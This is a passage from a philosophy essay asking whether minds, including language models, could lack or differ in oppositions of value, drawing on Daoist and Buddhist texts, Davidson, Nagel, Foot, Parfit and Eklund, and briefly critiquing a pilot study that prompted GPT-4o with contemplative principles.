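None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. A chess program gives up a pawn to save its queen, and few people would infer that losing the queen hurts. The pattern for desperation affects a model's behavior somewhat as desperation affects a person's, but Berridge's research on rats is a reminder that a reaction that looks like pleasure can occur without conscious pleasure.

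If language models are conscious, they could be philosophical Vulcans, with preferences but no affect, or they could have feelings that match some of the patterns. Asking them helps little. A person who says "that hurts" usually says it because it does, but a model could say it because people have often written those words in similar situations. Companies also train models how to talk about themselves, so a denial is weak evidence too.

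## Non-dual minds in Daoist and Buddhist thought

Daoist and Buddhist writers describe people who began with ordinary likes and dislikes and later went beyond them. Modern scholars often call such a mind non-dual. Going "beyond good and bad" could mean that a sage no longer has the opposition between them, or that the sage still has it but is not ruled by it. Similarly, a chess player could stop being disappointed by losses either by forgetting the rules or by no longer minding losing, but could still play only in the second case.

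### What "non-dual" means

The philosopher David Loy (2018), in *Nonduality*, a study that first appeared in 1988, counts at least five meanings of the word and concentrates on three. Patheos' *Reflecting on Nonduality and Zen and the Shape of a Spiritual Life* quotes his list, which in plainer words is:

1. Thinking that doesn't use opposed concepts, such as pure and impure.
2. The absence of plurality, so that the world isn't really a collection of separate things.
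3. The absence of a division between subject and object, for example between a person who sees and what she sees.

Only the first is directly about values. Someone could believe, as the Greek philosopher Parmenides did, that reality is a single unchanging thing and still prefer figs to olives. A pianist absorbed in a sonata may lose any sense of herself as separate from the music and still love playing it.

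In *Nondual Thinking* (1986), Loy sets out the usual complaint that choosing one half of an opposed pair keeps the other half alive: "my desire for success is equal to my fear of failure." This is a psychological version of the argument that good needs bad. The complaint may be true of a nervous exam candidate, but someone who buys a raffle ticket can hope to win without being afraid of losing.

Loy also stresses that none of the traditions he studies (Buddhism, Daoism and the Hindu philosophy of Vedanta) completely denies the everyday world of separate things. In a later introduction to his book, he writes that we need to "liberate" concepts rather than eliminate them, by which he means using whichever set of concepts suits the situation without clinging to any. Such a mind could still use oppositions of value. Some of the old texts describe this kind of mind, and others don't.

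### The beautiful and the not good

The *Daodejing* is a short collection of sayings that tradition attributes to a sage called Laozi. Its second chapter already appears on bamboo strips from a Chinese tomb of about 300 BCE. The chapter begins with the claim that once everyone recognizes the beautiful as beautiful, there is ugliness, and once everyone recognizes the good as good, there is the "not good". It then lists pairs that complete each other, such as difficult and easy, long and short, high and low, and before and after. The sage therefore acts without forcing anything and teaches without words.

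Most of these pairs are comparisons. A hill is high only beside something lower, just as Mackie's "great" can mean "greater than something else". Beauty and goodness are harder to treat this way. But the Chinese phrase opposed to "good" is literally "not good", which could cover neutral things as well as bad ones. The chapter may also be about what happens when people agree on a standard. If a village starts giving a prize for the best garden, many gardens will now count as losers, even though the gardens themselves are the same as before.

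In chapter 49, the sage is good both to people who are good and to people who aren't, though he can obviously tell them apart. Several other chapters recommend softness over hardness and low places over high ones, advice that seems to require having preferences.

Chapter 5 of the Daodejing comes closer to describing a mind with no oppositions of value. Heaven and earth treat all things as straw dogs, which people made for a ritual and threw away afterwards, and the sage treats people the same way. Heaven and earth may well have no values, but they presumably have no mind either. The sage of chapter 5 is consistent with the sage of chapter 49 if he helps people without favorites. In that case, he still distinguishes good from not good, but the distinction no longer determines how he treats people.

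### This and that

The *Zhuangzi* takes its name from a philosopher of the fourth century BCE, who probably wrote its first seven chapters. The second chapter relies on the word *shi* meaning both "this" and "right". Its opposite can be either *bi*, "that", or *fei*, "wrong". What one speaker calls "this" is "that" to someone across the table, and Zhuangzi thinks right and wrong depend on the speaker in a similar way. In his time, the schools of Confucius and Mozi each affirmed what the other denied. He doubts that anyone could settle such a dispute, since a judge who already agreed with one side could not settle it for the other, and a judge who agreed with both or neither would be no more help.

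Zhuangzi says that "this" and "that" lose their opposites at the hinge of the Way, from which one can respond to anything. *How Many Nondualities Are There?* (Loy, 1983) quotes a translation in which "self and other lose their contrariety", and takes the line as evidence for the non-duality of subject and object. But the words translated as "self" and "other" are *shi* ("this") and *bi* ("that"), and the surrounding passage is about people who contradict each other. The line therefore seems to be at least as much about opposed judgments, which is the sense of "non-dual" that concerns values.

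Someone can know that a word depends on a standpoint and still use it. A passenger on a boat knows that the bank on her left will be on her right when she turns around, but she can still tell a friend to look left. Zhuangzi illustrates this flexibility with a man who keeps monkeys. They are furious when he offers them three measures of nuts in the morning and four in the evening, then delighted when he changes the offer to four in the morning and three in the evening.

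The monkeys get seven measures either way, so the keeper loses nothing by agreeing. He has only stopped insisting on a difference that doesn't matter to him. He still prefers contented monkeys to angry ones, and he would presumably object if they asked for 20 measures.

Later in the chapter, a student asks whether the perfect person knows the difference between benefit and harm. His teacher, Wang Ni, answers that such a person doesn't feel hot when the marshes burn, and that even life and death make no difference to him, let alone benefit and harm. This could describe a mind without the opposition, but it mainly describes someone whom nothing can hurt, like Aquinas's God. A man who couldn't burn might have no use for the idea that fire is bad for him, but he could still know that it is bad for everybody else.

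### Huizi's objection

The fifth chapter ends with an argument about whether such a person is coherent. Zhuangzi has just said that the sage has a human form without human feelings, so that right and wrong can't get at him. His friend Huizi, a logician, objects, and the conversation goes as follows:

1. Huizi asks whether a person can really be without feelings. Zhuangzi says yes.
2. Huizi asks how we can call someone without feelings a person. Zhuangzi replies that the Way gave him a face and Heaven gave him a body, so why shouldn't we?
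3. Huizi answers that if we call him a person, he can't be without feelings.
4. Zhuangzi says this isn't what he means by feelings. He means that the person doesn't let likes and dislikes harm him inwardly, follows what is natural, and doesn't try to add anything to life.
5. Huizi asks how the person keeps himself alive if he adds nothing to life.
6. Zhuangzi repeats that the person has a face and a body and doesn't let likes and dislikes harm him. Then he tells Huizi that he is wearing himself out by leaning on trees and droning on about logical puzzles.

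Huizi's first objection is about the definition of a person. Zhuangzi offers a different definition, based on appearance and body, and Huizi replies by repeating his own. Even if Huizi is right about the word, he can show at most that we would need another name for a being without feelings.

At the fourth step Zhuangzi seems to retreat, because not being harmed by likes and dislikes is a much weaker claim than having no feelings. The translator A. C. Graham argued that *qing*, the word for "feelings", meant what is essential to a thing in this period. In his version, Huizi asks whether a man can lack what is essential to man, which is a much stronger objection, and Zhuangzi answers that by the essentials he means judging things right or wrong. The sage would then lack a habit of judgment rather than an emotion. In both versions, however, the sage keeps likes and dislikes from harming him,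 which suggests that he can still have them.

Huizi's best question, at the fifth step, resembles Kant's doubt that anything could motivate a being without pleasure or displeasure. Zhuangzi barely answers it. He could have said that a body largely looks after itself, so that a hungry man, like the healthy man in Spinoza's *Ethics*, eats without first judging that food is good. This answer is reasonable for eating but less convincing for planting millet in spring, which makes sense only to someone who considers hunger next winter worth avoiding.

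A story in chapter 18, probably by a later writer, also suggests that the feelings are still there. Huizi visits Zhuangzi, whose wife has died, and finds him drumming on a tub and singing. Zhuangzi says that at first he grieved like anyone else. Then he reflected that her life had come from a series of changes, like the four seasons, and that her death was another. He stopped weeping because he thought continuing would show that he didn't understand this.

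### Vimalakirti's silence

An unknown Indian author composed the *Vimalakirti Sutra* around the first or second century CE. Its hero is a wealthy layman who understands the Buddha's teaching better than the monks do. In one chapter, he asks a gathering of bodhisattvas, who have vowed to become buddhas for everyone's sake, how to enter non-duality. About 30 of them answer, each naming a pair of opposites and explaining how to get past it. One chooses arising and ceasing, and argues that nothing ever really arose, so nothing can cease. Others choose purity and impurity, or good and evil.

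Manjushri, the bodhisattva of wisdom, praises their answers but says they all still involve distinctions. In his view, entering non-duality means saying nothing and explaining nothing. He then asks Vimalakirti for an answer. Vimalakirti stays silent, and Manjushri applauds.

The silence avoids recommending non-duality over duality, which would create a new pair of opposites and take a side. One of the imaginary speakers in Loy's 1983 paper warns against this mistake and argues that we should accept both ways of experiencing the world without prejudice against either.

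But silence is poor evidence about what is going on in a mind, since people are also silent when they are asleep or upset. Earlier in the sutra, a goddess questions the monk Shariputra about liberation, and he falls silent because he thinks no words can express it. She criticizes him because she thinks words are no further from liberation than anything else.

The same goddess showers the company with flowers, which slide off the bodhisattvas but stick to the monks. Shariputra tries to brush his off because monks aren't supposed to wear flowers. She tells him that he, not the flowers, is making distinctions. The bodhisattvas presumably know the rule too, so they seem to differ from the monks in how attached they are to it.

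Vimalakirti plainly values some things over others. When visitors ask why he is ill, he says it is because all living beings are ill, and that he will recover when they do. He regards their suffering as something to end. Soon after Vimalakirti's famous silence, Shariputra wonders what everyone will have for lunch, and Vimalakirti sends for food. He still distinguishes good from bad, though he can set the distinction aside when it gets in the way.

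### No picking and choosing

The most literal recommendation of a mind without preferences is the *Xinxin Ming* ("Trust in Mind"), a Chinese poem of the Chan (Japanese: Zen) school. Tradition attributes it to Sengcan (died 606), but its author probably lived later. According to its opening lines, the supreme Way isn't difficult for those who don't pick and choose, and everything becomes clear to those who neither love nor hate.

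Taken at face value, this describes someone who is indifferent between any two outcomes. The idea isn't contradictory. An agent that is indifferent between all gambles even satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for consistent choice, because we can give every outcome a utility of 0, which gives every gamble an expected utility of 0. But these utilities don't explain anything the agent does, and it would be as willing to stand under a falling tree as to step aside.

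The poet still seems to have a preference. He calls the struggle between liking and disliking a sickness of the mind, and he clearly thinks clarity is better. A reader who gave up every preference would have no reason to follow his advice.

The advice makes more sense as a method. A doctor may tell an insomniac to stop trying to fall asleep. She follows this advice because she wants to sleep, but it helps only if she stops thinking about sleep. On this reading, the poem's reader still prefers clarity to confusion but no longer struggles for it. The opening lines alone describe a mind without the opposition, but the poem as a whole makes better sense if the opposition remains and no longer controls the mind.

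Zen teachers noticed the difficulty. Zhaozhou, a ninth-century master who liked to quote the opening line, told his students that as soon as anyone speaks there is picking and choosing, or else clarity, and that he himself didn't stay in clarity. A monk asked what he did value, then, and Zhaozhou said he didn't know. When the monk asked how he could then say that he didn't stay in clarity, Zhaozhou told him to bow and leave. Like Zhuangzi's reply to Huizi, this left the question largely unanswered.

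### How a buddha could teach

The problem was more acute for Indian Buddhist philosophers, many of whom thought that concepts distort reality by grouping different things together as if they were the same. A buddha sees things as they are, so a buddha should have no concepts, including good and bad. Yet Buddhists also believe that the Buddha taught for decades and adapted his words to each listener.

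In one well-known story, a woman whose child has died begs the Buddha for medicine, and he tells her to fetch a mustard seed from a house where nobody has ever died. She goes from door to door and learns that every family has lost someone. It is hard to see how he could have thought of this without knowing that she was grieving and that the search would help her.

In *On Being Buddha* (1994), Paul Griffiths reconstructs the traditional answer from Indian treatises. According to Maithani's *How a Buddha Acts*, Griffiths holds that a buddha acts in body, speech and mind, but without concepts. A buddha's awareness of what needs to be done simply results in the action. Buddhist authors compared this to a jewel that grants wishes without deciding to.

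The difficulty is in the phrase "what needs to be done". If a buddha is aware that the woman needs help, he sees her condition as one that ought to change, so the opposition between better and worse remains. If her grief merely triggers the right response, as a coin triggers a vending machine, the opposition is gone, but there is no longer any reason to call the response wise or compassionate.

John Dunne's *Thoughtless Buddha, passionate Buddha* (1996) contrasts two philosophers from around the seventh century, Candrakirti and Dharmakirti. Candrakirti held that ordinary mental activity stops completely when someone becomes a buddha. In his view, a buddha goes on helping people because of vows made long before, as a potter's wheel keeps turning after the potter stops pushing it.

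On Candrakirti's account, the opposition between suffering and relief is absent from the buddha, but it was present in the person who made the vows. We could compare this to a woman who leaves her fortune to a fund for poor students. The fund helps them for centuries after her death, although nobody there now has her wishes. But a buddha understood this way may not be a mind at all.

Dharmakirti's Buddha is more like a person. Dharmakirti argued that the Buddha is a reliable guide because he knows what people should pursue and avoid, and how to do it. It doesn't matter whether he also knows the number of insects in the world. Dharmakirti added that if seeing a long way made someone an authority, we should worship vultures. The Buddha has also practiced compassion over so many lives that it has become second nature.

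This easily explains the mustard seed, and it leaves the opposition between good and bad intact. But then the Buddha must use concepts when he teaches, and Dharmakirti himself thought concepts misrepresent the world. He could reply that a map also misrepresents the world, for example by coloring the main roads red, but doesn't mislead anyone who knows this.

Buddhists traditionally hold that a person is only a collection of physical and mental parts, and that "person" is a useful word for the collection. In *Buddhas as Zombies* (2011), Mark Siderits explores the more radical possibility that consciousness, too, is only a useful way of talking about what a complicated system does. His Robo-Buddha is a machine that responds to suffering as a buddha would, but without any inner experience. It could presumably choose the right words for a grieving mother.

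One problem is that this view departs from early Buddhism. In *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, a review of Siderits's later book on the subject, Chadha and Nichols point out that the Buddha of the early discourses "puts forward a dualist metaphysics". Another problem is that if experience is only a way of talking, it is unclear what the Robo-Buddha is meant to relieve, since we normally think suffering matters because of how it feels. I may come to believe that I am just a collection of parts, but it is much harder to believe that a toothache is only a way of talking.

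The Robo-Buddha also sorts situations into those that call for help and those that don't. Like a philosophical Vulcan, it lacks the felt opposition between pleasure and pain. It has no conscious judgments about what matters either. But its behavior follows the opposition between suffering and relief as closely as any doctor's.

### Acting without intending to

A buddha might be conscious and compassionate and still act without concepts. According to Maithani, the philosopher Jay Garfield thinks an ordinary person forms an intention between perceiving something and acting on it, while a buddha acts spontaneously and directly. In *How can a buddha come to act?*, Finnigan (2011) examines whether Buddhists can explain a buddha's ethical agency, and she criticizes one of Garfield's earlier proposals. Garfield conceded many of her points, but not the central one. The worry is serious because a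 spontaneous movement isn't necessarily a moral action. For example, a knee reflex that happened to close a gas tap wouldn't be an act of kindness.

Maithani tries to fill the gap with Donald Davidson's idea of a "pro-attitude", which covers any inclination to act, from love for one's child to a sudden wish to smoke. He suggests that a buddha has a lasting inclination to care for others that involves no concepts, and acts on it whenever it matches something the buddha is able to do. A buddha who passes an injured person on the road stops to help, while one in bed with flu has the same inclination but does nothing. Nor does a buddha approach every healthy passer-by to ask whether they need anything.

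A buddha must therefore respond differently to injured people and healthy ones. A mind can make such distinctions without concepts, as when a driver brakes for a child before having any thought about children. But a buddha inclined to relieve suffering treats it as something to remove, which is one side of an opposition of value. Maithani's proposal is also better at explaining how a buddha could bandage a wound than how he could come up with the errand for the mustard seed, which depends on a general truth about death.

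### What meditators report

Loy acknowledges that the Asian texts he discusses contain mostly assertions rather than arguments, and that the case for non-duality depends on experience, our own or that of people we trust. Researchers have tried to study such experiences by asking meditators about them.

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, studied what meditators call pure awareness, the experience of being aware, but of little or nothing in particular. Their online survey, offered in five languages, had 92 questions that people answered by marking a point on a line. They received 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. The median age was 52, and 77 percent of the participants meditated regularly. The most common techniques were Vipassana (44 percent) and Zen (35 percent), both Buddhist practices.

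Gamma and Metzinger then looked for groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together, and settled on 12 of these groups, called factors. According to *Validation of the Awareness Atlas*, one concerns time, effort and desire, and another concerns emptiness and awareness without an ego. The factor that bears most directly on valence is "Peace, Bliss and Silence". Peace and bliss are pleasant, so pure awareness, as many of these people remember it, seems more like the pleasant side of an opposition without the unpleasant side than like a neutral state.

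That conclusion is tentative. A factor shows that people who reported more peace also tended to report more bliss, not that everyone felt both. The participants were also volunteers, and many had learned from teachers and books what pure awareness was supposed to be like. They described it from memory, and a calm mood afterwards could easily have changed how they remembered a state that was itself neutral. It is also unclear how anyone could remember a state in which nothing happened.

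Even a perfectly neutral episode would not be an example of the mind that Zhuangzi and Vimalakirti describe. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* (Josipovic and Miskovic, 2020) distinguishes non-dual awareness from episodes in which people are less alert and experience very little. A mind with almost nothing in it has no oppositions of value because it has almost nothing to evaluate. The sages are supposed to remain free of likes and dislikes while they cook and argue, and even when their wives die. A questionnaire about pure awareness isn't designed to measure that.

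Meditators' conclusions about reality are even less reliable than their reports of feelings. Loy compares the disagreement between Buddhism and Vedanta to a disagreement about the sea. One person says only the water is real, because waves are just shapes it takes. Another says only the waves are real, because nobody has ever seen water without a shape. Both have seen the same thing. If Loy is right, a meditator who returns convinced that good and bad are illusions is offering one interpretation of an experience that others could have and interpret differently.

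### Prompting a language model with non-duality

Laukkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, propose building four Buddhist ideas into artificial intelligence: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. By non-duality they mean the absence of a strict boundary between self and other, which is closest to the third sense on Loy's list. The idea closest to having no fixed values is emptiness, which they interpret as holding every goal and belief lightly. They express it with a formula from predictive processing:

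F = ∫ q(s) log [q(s) / (p(o|s) p(s)^α)] ds.

p(s) is the probability the system assigns to each possibility s before observing o, p(o|s) is the probability of o if s is true, and q(s) is the probability the system assigns to s afterward. The system chooses the q(s) that minimizes F, and α controls how much p(s) counts.

Suppose a system initially favors one possibility over another by 9 to 1, then receives evidence that favors the second by 3 to 1. With α at 1, it still favors the first by 3 to 1. With α at 0.5, its starting odds shrink to 3 to 1, so the evidence leaves it undecided. With α at 0, it uses only the evidence and favors the second by 3 to 1.

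Laukkonen and colleagues treat goals as expectations of a similar kind, so lowering α would also weaken the system's preferences. However, a weak preference still has a direction, and it disappears only when α reaches 0. Weak preference also isn't quite what the old texts describe. A surgeon who strongly wants a patient to survive can do everything possible to save him and remain calm if he dies.

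A simpler experiment tested the ideas by adding instructions to GPT-4o's prompts. The model answered 100 potentially harmful requests, such as how to cheat on a test, under seven conditions. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Instructions added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation (reflecting on one's own assumptions first) | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
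| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

Every difference from the first row was statistically significant except the one for emptiness. The model also cooperated far more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

These results are weak evidence that non-duality in particular helps. The same model wrote the answers and graded them. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 percent of the grade, and the instructions asked for much the same qualities. A short refusal to help someone cheat is safe, but it would score badly on all three. There was also no comparison with an ordinary instruction of similar length, such as a request to think carefully and be kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling a model that self and other aren't separate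 is practically telling it to cooperate.

Laukkonen and colleagues call the experiments a pilot. They suggest that such principles could improve a system's behavior even if it experiences nothing, and that such a system would be something like a simple Robo-Buddha. But in their non-duality instruction, they warn the model that harming others "ultimately harms the unified whole". A model that follows this instruction may stop favoring itself over others, though it must still treat harm as bad.

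## Values with opposites other than ours

The sages in Daoist and Buddhist texts keep the human oppositions of value but become less attached to them. Another mind could be as attached to its values as we are to ours, but value things that no human does. The creature that flees lopsided things is a simple example. If a mind's concerns were stranger still, we might have no reason to call them values.

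### Davidson's argument for shared values

Some philosophers and linguists have thought that other peoples might see the world through concepts that have no counterparts in ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense when taken to the extreme. He begins with small misunderstandings, such as when a ketch sails by and your friend says "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged where that mast stands, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

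You can work this out only because you assume that he sees roughly what you see. Davidson thought we must assume the same about a complete stranger. We don't know what the stranger's sentences mean or what he believes, and we can't discover either without the other. So we start by supposing that most of the sentences he accepts are true, and look for meanings that would make them true. Davidson and others called this the principle of charity, though he thought we had no choice but to follow it. Until we have some interpretation, we can't find any mistakes, because we don't know what the stranger is claiming.

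Davidson allowed for local differences, which we can describe because we share so much else. He rejected the idea of a language we couldn't translate at all. He also rejected the conclusion that everyone shares one scheme, arguing that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same.

He extended the argument to values in a 1984 lecture, "Expressing Evaluations", which appears in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). The interpreter now starts by observing that a speaker would rather have one sentence true than another, without understanding either. The pattern of these preferences already reveals how likely the speaker thinks each sentence is. Davidson uses Richard Jeffrey's method, with the value of a statement that is bound to be true set at 0. If the speaker gives sentence S a probability of p, and D measures how welcome a sentence's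 truth would be, then

p × D(S) + (1 - p) × D(not-S) = 0.

In Davidson's example, a speaker equally wants two sentences to be true: "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". The truth of each is worth, say, 1. If the falsity of the first is worth -999, the probability that it is true must be 0.999, so the speaker is almost certain there will be no nuclear war. If the falsity of the second is worth -0.001, the probability that it is true is about 0.001, so the speaker hardly expects to find a quarter.

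The interpreter can't work out what the sentences mean from these numbers, so she has to look at what causes the speaker to accept them. If he becomes confident of a sentence whenever it rains, and more confident in a downpour than in a drizzle, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Davidson thought the same method applied to values. The interpreter has to assume that the same causes give the speaker much the same desires as they give her. He concluded that creatures with thoughts and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us", and that a creature nobody could understand, even in principle, would have no thoughts.

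Davidson's argument is more convincing for beliefs than for values. Suppose an interpreter learns what a creature's sentence means from what causes the creature to accept it, and the sentence means "That thing is lopsided". She then finds that the creature always prefers the sentence to be false. She has used shared beliefs to identify a value she doesn't share. Davidson himself accepts that decision theory doesn't rule out any particular preference.

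He could reply that she has to recognize the creature's flight as flight, and that she can do so only because she also moves away from what she wants to avoid. That seems right, but it means only that she and the creature both act on their preferences, and they could still like different things. The argument still suggests a limit on how many strange values an interpreter could discover at once. If the creature's tastes in food, company, safety and everything else were all unfamiliar, she might not be able to tell what it was chasing from what it was fleeing.

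### Values we could never understand

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument. He pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, a philosopher among them might argue that nothing could be true unless they could understand it. That philosopher would be wrong, and we might be in the same position compared with some other kind of being.

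Davidson had considered a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating and that we hadn't misunderstood them. This is a good question about our evidence, but the nine-year-olds could ask it about physicists, and relativity would still be true.

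Nagel's objection seems at least as strong for values. A toddler at a wedding can see that the adults are crying but has no idea what they find moving. She also can't tell a tactful speech from a tactless one, even though the guests wince only at the tactless one. Young children therefore can't grasp some of our own oppositions of value, and there may be others that no human ever learns to grasp.

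So our failure to interpret a mind doesn't prove that it has no values or that the idea of it is incoherent. But Nagel can't give an example of a mind we can't interpret, since we could interpret any example we understood. Such a mind fails the earlier test of positive conceivability, because we can't add details to it and check that they fit together. We can't even say whether its values come in opposed pairs.

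### Clasping one's hands three times an hour

Philippa Foot argued for a different limit. In the 1950s many philosophers thought that the attitude of the person making a judgment is what makes it moral, and that people could take such an attitude to anything. One of them, Richard Hare, held that a person's moral principles are the universal principles he acts on. Foot replied that never treading on the lines between paving stones wouldn't be a moral principle, even if somebody always kept to it and expected others to do the same. According to *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, she suggested that moral principles stand out by their seriousness and their concern with human good and harm.

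In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Philippa Foot compared "good" with pride. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued that someone who is proud of winning the prize for the best pumpkin can't intelligibly stay proud after learning that another person's pumpkin won. Nor can anyone be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless something in the background makes this an achievement, as it might well be for a patient recovering from a stroke.

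Foot imagined a man who thinks it his duty to clasp his hands three times an hour and praises others for doing so. She thought we could count his view as a moral judgment, rather than part of some game, only if he connected the clasping with human good or harm.

The man still has an opposition of value. For him, clasping counts in favor of how someone spent the hour, and forgetting to clasp counts against it. Foot's argument shows at most that this opposition isn't moral. One could try to extend the argument, as Anscombe did with the saucer of mud, by saying that we can't understand him as valuing the clasping unless he sees some point in it. But our difficulty in understanding him may not be a difficulty for him. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* likewise argues that Anscombe's and Quinn's examples of strange desires don't show what they are meant to show about desire and value.

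A background can also be alien. A creature whose blood stopped flowing unless it pressed its palms together every twenty minutes would have good reason to clasp them, to remind its friends to do the same, and to think badly of anyone who distracted them. Foot later argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that what counts as good in a living thing depends on how its kind lives. Deep roots, for example, are good in an oak. If so, another species could have quite different virtues from ours.

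Once we know about the creature's blood, its love of clasping turns out to be an ordinary wish to stay alive and keep its friends alive. Similarly, the creature that flees lopsided things could be afraid of disease, if a parasite on its planet makes its victims grow crooked. The better we can explain a strange value in terms of familiar ones, the less strange it is. A mind with thoroughly unfamiliar values would have to care about symmetry for its own sake, and we would have to accept that without further explanation.

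### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man with a preference that looks like a bare fact of this kind. As Parfit (1995) described him in an interview, the man cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose great agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday. He doesn't think the agony will hurt less on a Tuesday, or that somebody else will feel it.

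Parfit used the man to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He argued that the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, since it will be much worse, and that the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer it. Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She thinks that what a being has reason to do depends on what it already values, so someone with strange but perfectly consistent values need not be making any mistake. She thinks the man seems irrational because we haven't imagined him in enough detail.

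*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about Street's arguments, distinguishes several people who might fit Parfit's description. One is indifferent only in advance. He books an agonizing operation for Tuesday, but at midnight his preferences change and he tries to get out of it. For the rest of the week, he is in effect planning against what he will want on Tuesday.

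Street prefers the example of a man called Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays too. Each Tuesday his mind changes and he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday because he no longer minded his pain. Indy does seem reasonable, but as noted in the post, he has an ordinary reason to schedule pain for Tuesdays, which is that he suffers less then.

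In the post, he must therefore choose what a machine will do to him. It can make him fully experience intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or it can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he wasn't really indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

That is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, but it doesn't show that the man who chooses Tuesday is inconceivable, and the post doesn't claim that it does. We can say what he will do in any situation, and he need not contradict himself. Like the man who wanted a saucer of mud, he could meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Parfit and Street couldn't disagree about whether such a man has a reason to change unless both could imagine him.

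*The Politics of the Self* goes further and imagines creatures that divide into moments, each of which cares only about what happens to it at that moment. Such a creature might find its present pain bad but be indifferent to all its future pain. It would have difficulty finishing a sentence, because the moment that started the sentence wouldn't care how it ended. Parfit's man is much easier to imagine, since he plans normally for six days of the week.

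### Words that guide a different community

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund considers a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" play the same part in their lives as ours do, but apply to different things. People there recommend what they call good, try to bring it about, and regret falling short. Suppose their word "good" applies to symmetrical arrangements. They could be perfectly informed and always use the word correctly, and still spend their lives pursuing things we wouldn't call good.

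If we ask which community ought to adopt the other's words, the answer will probably favor the community whose meaning of "ought" we use. Eklund thinks this is a problem for people who believe that reality itself favors some ways of living over others. They want to say that the other community has gone wrong, and it isn't clear how they can say so without just using their own vocabulary.

They could reply that a word's role in guiding action determines what it applies to, so any word that guided action as "good" does would have to apply to good things. The lovers of symmetry would then be talking about the same thing as us and making mistakes about it, and a community like Eklund's, which makes no mistakes, would be impossible. But other words don't work this way. "Here", for example, plays the same role in everyone's speech and refers to a different place for each speaker. Without a special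 reason to think "good" is different, Eklund's community seems coherent.

A society with different values from ours would still have a word for what its members seek and a word for what they shun. They would argue, praise and apologize in these terms as we do, and only the things the words apply to would differ.

### A mind that divides objects differently

A mind could also have unfamiliar values because it sees different objects. Philosophers use the term "sortals" for words such as "car" and "tree", which determine what counts as one thing and how long it lasts. In *The Concept of Identity* (1982), Eli Hirsch invented some strange ones. An "incar" is any car or part of a car inside a garage, and an "outcar" is any car or part of a car outside one. When we would say that a car drives out of a garage, speakers of Hirsch's language would say that an incar shrinks to nothing at the door while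 an outcar grows there.

Suppose a mind has no word for vases. It calls the pottery that makes up a vase a "plim" indoors and a "plom" outdoors, whether the pottery is whole or in pieces.

| Event | What we would say | What this mind would say |
|---|---|---|
| A potter finishes a vase in her workshop | A vase begins to exist | A plim begins to exist |
| The vase falls and smashes on the floor | The vase is gone | The plim spreads out |
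| She sweeps the pieces into a box | The pieces move | The plim draws together |
| She carries another vase into the garden | The vase moves | A plim dwindles to nothing and a plom grows |

This mind agrees with us about where every bit of clay is at every moment, and predicts its movements as well as we do. It also distinguishes creation from destruction, since plims begin and end, but it draws the line in different places. If it values plims as we value heirlooms, it will watch calmly as a vase smashes but rush to stop anyone from taking one into the garden.

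An observer could instead explain this behavior by saying that the creature sees vases just as we do, but doesn't care whether they are broken and wants them kept indoors. Davidson said that no general principle or evidence can force us to decide whether people differ from us in their beliefs or in their concepts, and the same seems to be true of concepts and values. Suppose we carried one vase out of the kitchen and back, then asked the creature how many things had been in the kitchen today. An answer of "two" would suggest that it counts plims, although the observer could still say that its word for "how many" counts visits. The observer's explanation would become less believable as the translations became more contorted, but nothing would finally refute it.

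Sorting objects in this way doesn't determine what the creature cares about. Suppose it applied the same scheme to itself, so that an indoor self ended whenever it stepped outside. If it dreaded that ending as we dread death, it would never leave the house. But it might care about the outdoor self that came next exactly as we care about our own futures, and pack a coat for it. In that case, the end of the indoor self wouldn't upset it.

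A more radical mind would recognize no beginnings or endings. Empedocles came close to this view when he wrote that there is no real birth or death of mortal things, only the mixing and separating of the four roots, and that "birth" is just a name people use. A mind that thought entirely in these terms would lack the opposition between creation and destruction, not just draw it elsewhere. If it still greatly preferred mixing to separating, it would have replaced our opposition with the one Empedocles called Love and Strife. It would have no opposition here at all only if it were also indifferent to how the roots were arranged.

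### How much of the pattern humans share

If human languages differed greatly in how they contrast good and bad, we could study unfamiliar oppositions without having to imagine them. The largest early attempt to find out whether they do was *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975), by the psychologists Charles Osgood, William May and Murray Miron. In more than 20 communities with different languages or cultures, they and their colleagues asked teenage boys for words to describe 100 familiar nouns. They selected words that the boys used often and with many different nouns, found an opposite for each, and made each pair into a seven-step scale. Other boys then rated the nouns on these scales.

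The researchers looked for scales on which each noun got similar ratings. The most prominent group of scales in the combined results ran from good to bad, with pairs such as nice and awful. Two others ran roughly from strong to weak and from active to passive. The communities didn't always put the same nouns on the same side.

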